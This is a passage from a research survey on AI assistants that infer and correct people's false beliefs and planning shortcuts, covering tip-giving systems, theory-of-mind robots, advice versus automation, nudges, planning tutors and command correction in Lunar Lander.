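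The researchers created most of the misconceptions by withholding instructions. A player who has never heard that tomatoes need careful handling has no reason to doubt a tip about it. F might have a reason, for example if F has seen several doors of this make jam. One condition was closer to F's case because players had a reason for their false belief. The researchers had swapped the colours of the serving counter and an ordinary counter. The group with this misconception and a locked door improved the most, from 0.666 to 0.819. This suggests that tips can replace a mistaken belief as well as supply missing information, though the group had only five people, and none had held the belief for more than a few minutes.

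Players also did the same task in both attempts. SENSEI is meant to reduce mistakes on future tasks, and testing that would require giving players a new kitchen where the same facts matter. The study doesn't show whether players would remember the facts a week later, either.

### Beliefs about the present situation

SENSEI deals with beliefs about how things work. People usually hold false beliefs about the present situation because something changed while they weren't looking. An assistant that saw the change can often infer the false belief before the person makes a mistake.

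*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) gives the example of Bob, a rescue worker who plans to fetch a medical kit from room A, although the kit is in room B. The paper's program first works backwards from Bob's goal and finds that, for his plan to succeed, he must start in the hallway and the kit must be in room A. It then compares what the assistant believes about these conditions with what the assistant thinks Bob believes. If the two differ, the program searches for the shortest series of actions that would make them agree. The assistant can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A or, if it is a robot, carry the kit there so that his plan works.

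In Shvo and colleagues' simulated problems, the program chose to speak 74% of the time when both options were open. They attribute this partly to how they set up the problems, since telling someone a fact usually took one action and moving an object took several.

They also tested the messages on 40 people recruited online, who played members of an emergency team. The researchers first gave them false information, such as the wrong location for a supply tent. None of the 40 made a workable plan before the assistant's message, and all did afterwards. In a second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%. This shows that the messages contained the information people needed. It is weak evidence that people would give up beliefs of their own, because participants had been told the original location only by the researchers and could easily accept a newer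 report.

To use this method outside a written scenario, an assistant must keep track of who has seen what. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) does this with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Its technical appendix describes a kitchen in which Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves, and Bob then moves it to another. The robot updates its record of where the bowl is and where Bob thinks it is, but not where Alice thinks it is, because she wasn't in the room. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, the robot infers that she will want the bowl and will look in the wrong cabinet, so it tells her where the bowl is now.

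The researchers showed people videos of this scene and two others. Viewers rated the robot significantly more helpful, and better at recognising what people were thinking, than a version with deficient reasoning about beliefs. But the researchers had staged parts of the videos, for example by pausing one recording to put a phone charger in the robot's hand. The viewers also weren't receiving the help themselves, so their ratings show only that people like the idea of it.

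### Choosing the smallest sufficient correction

Most of the false beliefs an assistant finds don't matter to what the person is doing, so it has to choose which to correct. Researchers in explainable planning, who study how a program can justify its plans to people, face a similar choice. A plan may look wrong to someone whose picture of the task differs from the program's. In model reconciliation, the program compares its own model of the task with the person's and looks for a small set of corrections to the person's model that would let them make sense of the plan. Hiranaka and colleagues point out that this work typically assumes the program already knows the person's model and uses it to explain the program's behaviour. An assistant for F has to infer the model first, and then improve F's plan rather than explain its own.

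The same kind of search works for both purposes. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) uses it for a robot and a person cooking pasta together. While the person is fetching the pasta from another room, the robot turns on the stove, salts the water and cleans the counter, which leaves the person with three outdated beliefs. The person can see that the stove is on after returning, so the robot doesn't need to correct that belief. It can also ignore the belief about the counter, which has nothing to do with the pasta. But the person can't see the salt in the water and might add more.

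Favier and colleagues call a false belief relevant if it changes what the person is likely to do next or what that action would achieve. When the robot predicts a relevant false belief, it lists every fact the person is wrong about. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections that leaves no relevant false belief, checking single facts first, then pairs, then larger sets. In the kitchen, it tells the person only about the salt. It can also avoid the message by waiting to add the salt until the person is back and can watch.

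The planner found a workable plan for all 1,536 generated test problems. More than 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief at some point, but only 72.6% of the plans included a message, or 68.1% when the robot could also delay its actions. The reduction in messages is modest. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether people notice or prefer the shorter messages.

At the fork, a correction can be enough to fix one choice but not the next. Suppose F doubts the door and also thinks the reward behind it is 4 instead of 10. F values B at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The table shows what F would choose, ignoring noise, after hearing one fact, both or neither. The last column is for a second fork, where the only difference is that the reward for A is 5.

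| What the assistant tells F | F's value for B | F's choice when A pays 2 | F's choice when A pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | A | A |
| The reward is 10 | 1 | A | A |
| The door opens | 4 | B | A |
| Both facts | 10 | B | B |

To correct F's choice at the first fork, the assistant only needs to say that the door opens. F would still be wrong about the reward, but that error wouldn't matter until A's reward exceeded 4. An assistant that takes future tasks into account, as SENSEI is meant to, may therefore have reason to say more than the present choice requires.

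A true statement can also make a choice worse if it corrects only one of two errors that cancel out. If F thought the reward was 30, F would value B at 0.1 × 30 = 3 and correctly take it. If the assistant told F only that the reward is 10, F would value B at 1 and take A instead. So the assistant has to predict what the person will do after each correction, as Favier and colleagues' robot does, as well as check that the correction is true.

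The assistant also needs the right test for whether it has told the user enough. If it tells Bob only that the kit isn't in room A, they will agree that his plan will fail, but Bob still won't know where to go. For the kitchen robot, the researchers also required that, by the end, there be at least one plan that both the robot and the person believe will work. The robot must then either tell Alice where the bowl is, as well as where it isn't, or put it back.

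### Waiting until the belief matters

An assistant can reduce interruptions further by waiting. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) describes a test in which a robot watches people in simulated homes and should stay silent until a false belief or an unspoken need blocks someone's progress. In the paper's example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while he is busy with something else, then helps when he looks for the apple and can't find it.

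The researchers' system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. It acts only if the tables differ and it infers that the difference is stopping the person. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes in which someone needed help, and stayed silent in 99.9% of those in which nobody did, but it completed the task in only 14% of episodes. GPT-5.4, an older model by now, stepped in at the right time in 11% and completed the task in 4%. Without the table of people's beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks.

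The high silence score is weak evidence of skill, because one of the comparison models scored 100% on silence by never intervening. *GOMA* (2024) also identifies speaking only when necessary as a difficulty for robots that work with people, and MindHelper shows that current systems are much better at staying quiet than at recognising when to speak.

In the apple example, the robot takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to David without telling him where it was. David gets what he wanted, but he might look in the wrong place again next time if he didn't notice where the robot found it.

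An assistant that waits for someone to get stuck would also never help F, who takes route A, collects the 2 and doesn't realize that anything went wrong. David's false belief gets him stuck because he looks for the apple and can't find it, but F's false belief keeps F away from the door that would expose it. To help F, the assistant would need a rule more like Favier and colleagues', which depends on whether the belief changes the person's next action.

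Sometimes an assistant has to intervene before the user acts. In another scene with the Pepper robot, Bob is about to tell Alice about Eve's birthday party, not knowing that Eve is standing just outside the open door. The robot has to warn Bob or close the door before he speaks, because it can't restore the secret once Eve has heard.

### When the information doesn't help

SENSEI's unhelpful tips show how often an assistant may tell people what they already know. SENSEI can be more cautious if it requires a higher probability before flagging a gap, or waits until it detects the gap at several steps in a row. With settings chosen for each task, average precision across the three simulated tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.86, but average recall fell from 0.77 to 0.66. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary message does, which "Choosing the help when the diagnosis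 is uncertain" discusses.

The user may also not believe the message. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, had people watch an experimenter put three coloured balls into three boxes. The experimenter then swapped two of the balls while the participant was outside the room filling in a questionnaire. Afterwards, the participant asked a Pepper robot to point out the balls in a certain order. The robot tried to correct the false belief about where the balls were with 50 of the 98 participants. It was right every time, but only eight people accepted the correction.

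Some participants said the robot's correction made them suspicious, and others said they trusted the experimenter more. Several wanted to know what had happened. Their doubts were reasonable, since they had seen the balls go into the boxes and the robot gave them little reason to think anyone had moved the balls. This may be why the result differs so much from that of the online study, in which all 40 participants, who had never seen the supply tent for themselves, used the new information.

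How much trust a correction needs depends on how sure the user already is. Suppose F thinks that there is a 0.9 chance that the door is permanently stuck and a 0.1 chance that it works, and that the assistant is right about such doors with probability r. After hearing "that door opens", F's belief that it does becomes

0.1 × r / (0.1 × r + 0.9 × (1 − r)).

F prefers B when this exceeds 0.2, which happens when r is above about 0.69. Someone who is 99% sure which box holds the green ball would believe the robot over their own memory only if they thought the robot was right more than 99% of the time.

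The assistant can make this easier by giving its evidence along with the fact. Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. They didn't test this fuller explanation, but several participants had asked for it. An assistant could similarly tell F when it last saw the door open. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result, finding that considering people's desires and beliefs makes a robot more transparent and reduces misunderstandings.

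Users shouldn't always believe the assistant, though, because it can have false beliefs too. In simulations described in the technical appendix on the Pepper robot, a robot that is mistaken about where a medical kit is can sincerely send Bob to the wrong room, which makes his search take longer.

SENSEI may also treat a valid plan as an error, because it looks for gaps in the user's knowledge that explain why the plan differs from the expert's. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge this risk for open-ended tasks. Their measure of improvement has the same weakness, because a player who found an equally good plan with different steps would score lower than one who copied the expert.

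The way they simulate a missing skill shows how easily this could happen. To represent a cook who can't tell whether a jar holds salt or sugar, they assign checking a cost of 10,000 in the cook's model, so the cook's planner avoids it. A cook who knows how to check but hates doing it would also have a high cost for checking and could produce the same plan. Likewise, the assistant could give D a tip about how the door opens, even though D has a private reason to avoid route B.

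Hiranaka and colleagues also trained a version of the system with another simulated learner in place of the expert. This version flagged fewer gaps, and on the breakfast task its precision rose from 0.663 to 0.923 while its recall fell from 0.762 to 0.635. They see this as a step towards settings where no definitive expert exists. But the system would still attribute differences between two people's plans to differences in knowledge, even when they want different things.

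None of these corrections helps user L. SENSEI assumes that people plan rationally with whatever they know, so it must explain L's choice of route A by some gap in L's knowledge. It would probably give L a tip that the door opens, which L already knows. This may explain some of the unhelpful tips in the soup game, because a player who knows how to open a door but doesn't work out that it leads to a shorter path makes the same moves as one who can't open it.

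A more accurate localisation network wouldn't solve this problem. Hiranaka and colleagues use the number of gaps as a substitute for regret because they assume a user with no gaps would act like the expert. But L has no gaps and still loses 8 at every such fork. If L keeps taking A after the tip, the assistant can instead advise L on what to do, which is the subject of "Doing the planning for the user".

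## Doing the planning for the user

L already knows that the door opens, so an assistant has to help L plan. It can do the computation for L and point out an action that L has overlooked. It can also make looking ahead easier for L, or teach L to do it, and leave L to find the action.

### Advice the user can reject

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) studies advice of the form "have you considered this action?" In one example, an architect designs a house for a new client. The architect knows how to design houses but can't examine every possible design or say exactly what makes one better than another. The assistant therefore has to work out during the job what the architect wants and where the architect's planning falls short.

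In their model, the user first picks an action with the noisy-choice formula. The user then compares that action, a, with the assistant's suggestion, a′, and switches with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

Both action values are the user's own, including any errors in the user's beliefs or planning. The β in this formula can be higher than the one for the first choice, because comparing two actions is easier than finding the best of many. With β = 1, the fork gives these probabilities for a user who first picked route A:

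| User | The user's value for B minus the value for A | Probability of switching to B |
|---|---|---|
| F, who doubts that the door opens | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| L, still looking one step ahead | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| L, once the assistant points out the second step | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.9997 |
| D, if a private reason makes B worth 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |

Suggesting B without explanation works even less often on L than on F, because L judges the suggestion with the same short planning that caused the mistake. The assistant has to show L where B leads, for example by saying "B gives you nothing at first, but there is a 10 behind the door." De Peuter and Kaski tested only suggested actions, but they propose adding material, such as a visualisation, to help convince the user.

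The assistant uses the rule to predict how the user will respond. As in the work on forgetting, it uses particle filtering to maintain a set of guesses about what the user wants and which biases the user has. It then runs many simulations, drawing one guess for each and working out what such a user would do after different suggestions. It makes the suggestion with the best average result.

### Planning a day trip and running a shop

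De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant on simulated users in two tasks. In the first, the user planned a day trip by choosing from 100 attractions. The value of a trip depended on how well the attractions matched the user's interests and how much they cost. The user could add nothing more once the trip exceeded 12 hours. About half of the 75 users refused to consider any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. This limited which trips they examined, even though they had no false belief about the distant attractions.

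The researchers compared advice with three kinds of automation. One watched the user plan, inferred what they wanted and then took over. Another first asked the user to choose between pairs of trips. The third planned by itself but could hand control back to the user when it was uncertain. From 18 interactions onward, users who received advice had significantly better trips than users of any of the automated systems. Advice started at a disadvantage because the trip began empty and each user decision could change only one attraction. A version that could both give advice and directly change the trip pulled ahead after eight interactions, partly because it could add distant attractions that the user would have refused to consider.

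When the assistant misjudges what the user wants, the user can ignore its advice, but an automatic change goes straight into the trip. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to this difference.

In the second task, the user ran a business with three products and had to decide how much of each to make before knowing the demand. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out meant losing future business. The table gives the average total reward over 50 decisions, with later rewards discounted.

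| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| Automation that could hand control back | 163.1 |
| Automation after inferring rewards (best version) | 165.6 |
| Advice combined with automation | 175.0 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Automation that already knew the user's rewards | 187.6 |

The 165.6 figure slightly understates automation's performance, because that version let the user work alone for ten decisions before taking over. But the version that could hand control back never did so in this task, and it still reached only 163.1. Automation that knew the user's rewards did slightly better than advice, so the weaker versions probably did worse mainly because they didn't know what the user wanted.

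Advice also took more effort from the user, who had to make all 50 decisions. If the user could make only a few decisions, it was best to automate from the start. The section "Acting for the user and overriding a choice" covers the arguments for and against taking over.

These results come from users who followed the same acceptance rule that the assistant used to predict them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that rule is wrong. The rule also leaves out the effort real people have to spend checking a suggestion, which Zhu and colleagues' acceptance formula subtracts.

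### Assuming a bias instead of inferring it

To find out how much the diagnosis contributed, De Peuter and Kaski also tested assistants that made a fixed assumption about users' biases. In the day-trip task, one assumed that nobody had the 500-metre habit and another assumed that everybody did. Both did significantly worse than the assistant that inferred the habit, but only after 11 interactions. Until then, there were good attractions nearby that users would accept whether or not they had the habit.

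The full assistant identified the habit with 95% accuracy after two interactions. The diagnosis was easy because the habit was either present or absent and the assistant knew exactly what form it took.

In the inventory task, the users overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees. The assistant that inferred this bias scored 185.5, compared with 179.9 for one that assumed optimism, 175.5 for one that assumed no bias and 173.3 for one that assumed pessimism. The difference was statistically significant, though from only 20 runs. Even the assistant that assumed no bias improved on the unaided user by 51.8, or 84% of the improvement from inferring the bias, so most of the benefit in this task came from getting good suggestions at all.

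The inventory bias is hard to classify as a false belief or a planning limit. De Peuter and Kaski assume that the user knows how demand varies but can't plan with the whole range of possibilities. The user instead plans for a single number:

planned demand = average demand + θ × standard deviation.

If demand averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a user with θ = 1 plans as if customers will buy exactly 3. Someone who believed customers would buy exactly 3 would make the same decisions. The shortcut is a computational limit, but it looks like a false belief, as does user S's habit of leaving the door out of the plan.

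The assistant doesn't need to know whether the user has a false belief or is using a shortcut to choose its next suggestion, because both users would judge the suggestion in the same way. It does need to know this before offering information. Telling the user that demand averages 2 would correct the false belief, but the user with the shortcut already knows this. Even an accurate average wouldn't give that user a good plan, because the best amount to make also depends on how much demand varies and on whether running out costs more than storing the surplus.

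### A recommendation is also evidence

The 0.27 probability that F switches assumes that the suggestion doesn't change F's beliefs. But if F trusts the assistant, F may reason that it probably wouldn't recommend B if the door were stuck. Suppose F thinks that the assistant would recommend B 90% of the time if the door worked and 10% of the time if it were stuck. The recommendation then raises F's probability that the door works from 0.1 to 0.5, by the formula that "Supplying the missing information" gives for a direct statement about the door. F now values B at 5, and the probability of switching rises from 0.27 to 0.95. Advice that does the user's planning can therefore also give the user information.

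The same difficulty comes up in research on defaults, the options people get if they don't choose. *Framing the Default* gives three explanations for why people tend to stay with a default: it saves effort, it keeps things as they are, and people take it as a recommendation. Saving people effort resembles helping them plan, while a recommendation gives them information.

So if a user accepts a suggestion, the assistant can't conclude that the user was L and has now seen the second step. The user might be F with a new belief about the door, or L trusting the advice without looking further ahead. The user's next choice may distinguish these cases. F would now be more willing to go through other doors of the same make, while L would take A again at a similar fork unless the assistant repeated the advice.

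Trust also weakens the protection that advice is supposed to give. In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, users rejected bad suggestions because they compared them with their own action values. A user who treats every recommendation as strong evidence will accept more of the bad ones. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could lead users to follow bad advice, and suggest including those biases in the assistant's model of the user. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model could exploit a user's biases to weaken their control.

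### Advice the user follows only sometimes

Good advice can make things worse if the user follows only part of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example. A user can go left for a certain reward of 0.5, or right to a second choice, where going right again earns 1 and going left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5. If they ever reached the second choice, they would guess.

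Suppose the assistant recommends the best plan, and the user follows each recommendation with probability a and otherwise does what they would have done alone. There are two possibilities at the start:

- With probability 1 − a, the user ignores the advice, goes left and earns 0.5.
- With probability a, the user goes right. At the second choice, they follow the advice with probability a and earn 1, or else guess and earn 0 on average. Reaching the second choice is therefore worth a.

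The expected reward is (1 − a) × 0.5 + a × a, or

(1 − a)/2 + a².

This is less than 0.5 whenever a is between 0 and 0.5. The assistant draws the user away from a safe reward and towards a choice where they need help again, and the user then often ignores that help.

| Probability of following each suggestion | Reward if the assistant recommends the best plan | Reward if it recommends what suits this user |
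|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the assistant recommends going left at the start if a is below one half and right if a is above it. To decide, it values the second choice at what this user will probably earn there, not at the 1 that a perfect player would earn.

Dieckow and Murena extend this to longer tasks by treating a suggestion as an action that only sometimes takes effect. The assistant plans with modified dynamics:

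T′(s′ | s, suggestion) = a × T(s′ | s, suggestion) + (1 − a) × Σ π(u | s) × T(s′ | s, u).

Here π(u | s) is the probability that the user would take action u without advice, and the sum runs over all the user's actions. The best plan under T′ gives the best advice for this user. The paper proves that if the assistant knows π and a, such advice can't leave the user worse off on average than no advice.

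They tested this in a simulated grid where some landmarks attracted the user and others repelled them. Across 20 randomly generated sets of preferences, advice fitted to the user earned more on average than recommending the best route, especially when the user rarely followed suggestions. The fitted advice did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow it.

In another test, the assistant had to learn the user's habits while helping. For users who followed at most 30% of suggestions, it did significantly better than an assistant that recommended the best route, and it matched one that knew the user's habits from the start. When users followed advice less and less over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments.

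Dieckow and Murena did not test real people, and their small example assumes that the user follows good and bad suggestions equally often. Under De Peuter and Kaski's rule, someone who reached the second choice and saw that one side gained 1 and the other lost 1 would usually accept the good suggestion. Advice is therefore most likely to backfire on people who follow it haphazardly or who can't judge it when it matters.

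The user's next step depends on the cause of the mistake. Suppose someone who reaches the door on route B can still turn back and collect 1.5. If L takes the suggested first step of B, the 10 is only one step away, so L goes through the door. If F takes the same step, F still values the door at 1 and turns back. Ignoring noise, F ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 available on A. The assistant should recommend B to L, but to F only if F will also come to believe that the door opens.

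### Bringing distant rewards forward

The assistant can also change the problem so that the user only needs to plan a few steps ahead. *Gamification of Behavior Change* describes how Falk Lieder and his colleagues calculated the points a to-do list should award for each action. The points are proportional to how much the action raises or lowers the person's future happiness, so the best action in the long run also looks best right away.

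At the fork, one way to do this is to set

points = best total still available after the action − best total still available before it.

Taking A ends the task and reduces the points available from 10 to 0, a loss of 10, while the first step of B keeps all 10 available. L, who looks one step ahead, compares 2 − 10 = −8 for A with 0 for B and takes B with a probability of 0.9997.

Going through the door then earns 10 and loses 10 points, because nothing is left afterwards. Each route loses 10 points in total, so the points don't change the choice of anyone who adds them up to the end. F values A at −8 and B at 1 − 10 = −9, so F still prefers A by 1, and D also still prefers A. The points change only L's choice, provided that F and D don't treat them as a hint, whereas recommending B might sway all three.

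The points have to balance in this way. If people earned points for approaching the door and lost none for walking away, they could collect points forever by going back and forth. The user also has to care about the points, and the assistant has to know the long-run value of each action to the user. A to-do list partly solves this last problem because people enter their own goals.

Scientific American reports an experiment in which Lieder's team gave 120 people a list of writing assignments. Of those who used the tool, 85% completed every assignment, compared with 56% of those who didn't. The difference is large, but it doesn't show what had been holding people back. Immediate points could help someone who puts off writing because they haven't thought about the benefit, and also someone who has thought about it but gives in to something more pleasant.

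In such a tool, smaller steps may help people get started by giving them a nearer goal, while rewards may help them persist. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, Garg and Schooler (2026) asked 238 people to name a real task they had been putting off, then gave them 15 minutes to work. Those who divided the task into smaller steps felt more engaged than a control group. Adding a reward didn't increase engagement, but it made people more willing to continue. The study measured only what people reported during and just after a short session.

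### Teaching people to look ahead

Points and suggestions help L only while the assistant provides them. If L learned to look two steps ahead, L could manage similar forks alone. A planning tutor is what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call a "boost", which improves what people are able to do, as distinct from a nudge, which changes what they do.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a tutor built around a game in which people move a spider through a web to one of its corners. Every location on the way has a hidden reward or penalty, which the player can click to reveal for $1. These clicks show how the player plans, so the tutor can respond to the planning as well as the route.

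The amounts are up to 4 on the first step, up to 8 on the second and up to 48 on the third, so it is best to inspect the last step first. A simplified version with two routes and a single click shows why. A location on the last step is equally likely to hold −48, −24, 24 or 48. If the player looks at one and finds a positive number, they take that route and gain 36 on average. Otherwise they take the other route, which is worth 0 on average. The look is therefore worth half of 36, or 18, minus the $1 fee, or 17. A look at the first step, where the amounts are −4, −2, 2 and 4, is worth only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

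The tutor does this calculation for every click the player could make, allowing for later clicks as well. It then scores the click the player actually made:

loss = value of the best available click − value of the player's click.

In the simplified version, a player who looked at the first step would have a loss of 16.5. After a poor click, the tutor imposes a delay and highlights the locations the player should have inspected. It also responds if the player moves too early or keeps clicking for too long.

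The researchers compared this with feedback on the moves, such as "you should have gone left", and with practice alone. Everyone then played without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random and 100 is the best achievable score or close to it.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three-step game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
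| Five-step flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equally large rewards at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip with hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the three-step game, players who got planning feedback started at the far end on 97.7% of attempts, compared with 66.1% for players who only practised. This difference accounted for all of the improvement in their scores. Telling players which move they should have made didn't help, although that correction would have fixed the move itself. This is a good reason to teach L to look past the first step instead of only recommending B, at least if L will meet many such forks.

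The road-trip results are less encouraging. People had to find cheap hotels on the way to a city with an airport, and prices varied most in the airport cities, so it again made sense to check the end of the trip first. People who got feedback on their planning did so on 46.3% of trips, far less often than in the original game, and their scores weren't significantly better than those of people who got feedback on their moves. Callaway and colleagues think the benefit in everyday life would probably be smaller still, because both tasks were part of one experiment and people could easily guess they were related.

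Another experiment tested the delay and the highlighted advice separately. Together they raised the score from 75.8 to 87.5, but neither had a significant effect alone. People also kept using the strategy in a new setting where it wasn't especially useful, so the tutor taught them a habit but not necessarily when to use it. L might likewise learn to check the second step everywhere, including at forks where the best reward comes first.

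### Nudges for people who stop searching early

An assistant can make the most useful thinking easier without changing a person's planning habits. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) treats a nudge as a change in how much effort particular mental steps take. The paper's program predicts which steps a person will take after the change, then picks the change that leads to the best decision after subtracting the effort the person spends making it.

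They recruited 150 people for a game with six options. Each option's payoff depended on the colour of a randomly drawn ball. The players knew the odds for each colour, but many of the payoffs were hidden and cost one point per click to reveal. The program could remove up to six clicks in total, and it had access to the hidden payoffs when choosing which clicks to remove. In the comparison games, the same number of clicks were removed at random.

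| | Random reductions | Chosen reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the option chosen | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Points spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net points | 81.55 | 89.66 |

Players chose better options and spent less finding them. The program assumed that people choose each click as though it were their last before deciding. This assumption only approximates how people search, but it was good enough to improve their choices.

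Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, extend the method to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. They also tested a version in which the program reveals some values at the start. In that test, according to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), players chose among five baskets of prizes with six values already visible, and lost two points for each further value they revealed. Three of the six visible values were always chosen at random. The other three were also chosen at random in some games, were the most extreme values in others, and were chosen by the program in the rest. Each participant played ten games of each kind.

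*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports average earnings of 163 points with random values, 170 with extreme values and 175 with the program's choice. Most of the improvement came from the simple rule of showing extreme values, though a model of how people search added five more points.

The other tests show that a nudge helps only if it points to something useful. When a sensible rule chose the default basket, 88% of people took it, compared with 51% when it wasn't the default, and average earnings rose from 161 to 175. Suggesting random baskets brought little or no improvement, but people still took the suggested basket 35% of the time when the suggestion came before their first choice and 25% when it came afterwards.

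Like advice, these nudges may carry information. If the assistant makes one payoff unusually easy to reveal, a player who understands the assistant's purpose can guess that this payoff matters. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths acknowledge that their method does not account for such reasoning.

The same method can also steer people towards an option they wouldn't otherwise want. The designer only has to change the program's goal from helping people decide well to making them as likely as possible to choose one option. The program will then make it easy to discover that option's advantages or the other options' drawbacks. It could steer D this way without giving any false payoffs.

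## Acting for the user and overriding a choice

Information and advice still leave the user to act, which is little help to someone with half a second to stop a spacecraft from hitting the ground. An assistant placed between the user and the machine can change the user's command, either to produce the result the user expected (command correction) or to produce a different one (an override).

Acting for the user and overriding the user's choice can look identical from outside. Suppose user M wants route B and presses the right-hand of two buttons, but the buttons are wired the wrong way round, so that button leads to A. If the assistant takes M to B, it has corrected M's command. If user L presses the same button expecting to go to A and the assistant takes L to B, it has overridden L's choice. In both cases the user presses the button for A and travels B, so the cases differ only in which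 route the user expected.

### Delivering the expected result

Reddy and colleagues developed a form of command correction that they call internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It starts from an estimate of the user's internal model, which inverse soft Q-learning can supply. When the user gives a command, the program uses that model to predict what the user expects to happen. It then searches the available actions for the one whose real result comes closest:

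executed action = the a′ that minimises D( T_user(s′ | s, a) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a′) ).

Here a is the user's command, s is the present state, T_user is the internal model and T_real is the real dynamics. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s′) × log( P(s′) / Q(s′) ).

It is 0 when the two sets match, and it becomes large when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely.

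Suppose M is 90% sure that the right-hand button leads to B, and that each button leads where it is wired to go 95% of the time. M presses the right-hand button. The divergence is 2.38 for the right-hand button and 0.02 for the left-hand one, so the program carries out the left-hand command. The program doesn't need M's reason for wanting to go to B. Reddy and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier systems, which needed either a description of the task or feedback from the user.

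The method assumes that people want what they expect, which can go wrong with a pessimist. When the reward behind the door rises to 30, F takes B and pushes the door, while still thinking that it will probably stay shut. Suppose F could also wait, which leaves the door shut, and each action fails 1% of the time. F expects a push to open the door with probability 0.1. That expectation is much closer to the real result of waiting (a divergence of 0.14) than to the real result of pushing (3.82). The program would therefore wait, leaving the door shut when F wanted it open. The problem disappears if users expect one definite result from each command, since nobody would push a door they were certain would stay shut.

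The correction worked well in simulations where users had definite expectations. For example, the user who ignored inertia mostly moved straight to the target once the program translated each key press.

### Twelve players and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After some practice, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. Players tended to crash because they flew as though gravity were weaker than it was. The internal model that best explained their commands was a slower version of the game with weaker forces.

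Players landed successfully much more often with the correction and crashed much less. Reddy and colleagues plot the rates without stating averages, but the differences were large compared with the variation between players (F(1, 11) = 109.58 for landings and 126.33 for crashes). The spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average with the correction. Assisted players performed 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 on their own, and this rapid switching between thrusters helped keep the craft steady.

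The players rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

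The first two rows show that with command correction, players felt much more strongly that the game was doing what they intended, even though the program often replaced their commands. Their rating for "my actions were carried out" didn't change significantly. The help was far from perfect, since on average players still disagreed that they had avoided crashing (last row).

It is less clear that the players had a false belief. A player who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts late would also fly as though it ran more slowly. Reacting late is a limit on computation, and the correction might help such a player just as much. The researchers also didn't compare their method with a cruder one that made the craft gentler for everybody, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the diagnosis. The diagnosis wasn't very specific to each player either. When a player had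 the assisted rounds first, the program used a model fitted to earlier players, and a model later fitted to that player's own flying was the same.

The correction may also leave a false belief in place. Players said they understood the physics better with help, but the physics hadn't changed. The program was making the craft behave more as they expected. Without the program, they might fly no better than before. This matters a great deal for a trainee pilot, but little for someone who will always have the assistant, such as the user of a prosthetic limb.

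### Changing the display or sharing the task

The doctoral dissertation *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) covers both this study and a method that changes what users see while leaving their commands alone. The method addresses false beliefs about the present situation. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the program estimated how each of 12 players misjudged the craft's tilt from an on-screen indicator. It then exaggerated the indicator by an amount chosen for each player, which helped them keep the craft more level. In a driving game with a delayed picture, the program predicted the car's current position and showed the player that instead of the outdated view.

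This keeps the user in control of every action, but the exaggerated indicator gives the player a wrong reading to make their belief more accurate. If the program misjudges the player's error, or a different player takes over the controls, the display will mislead whoever is playing.

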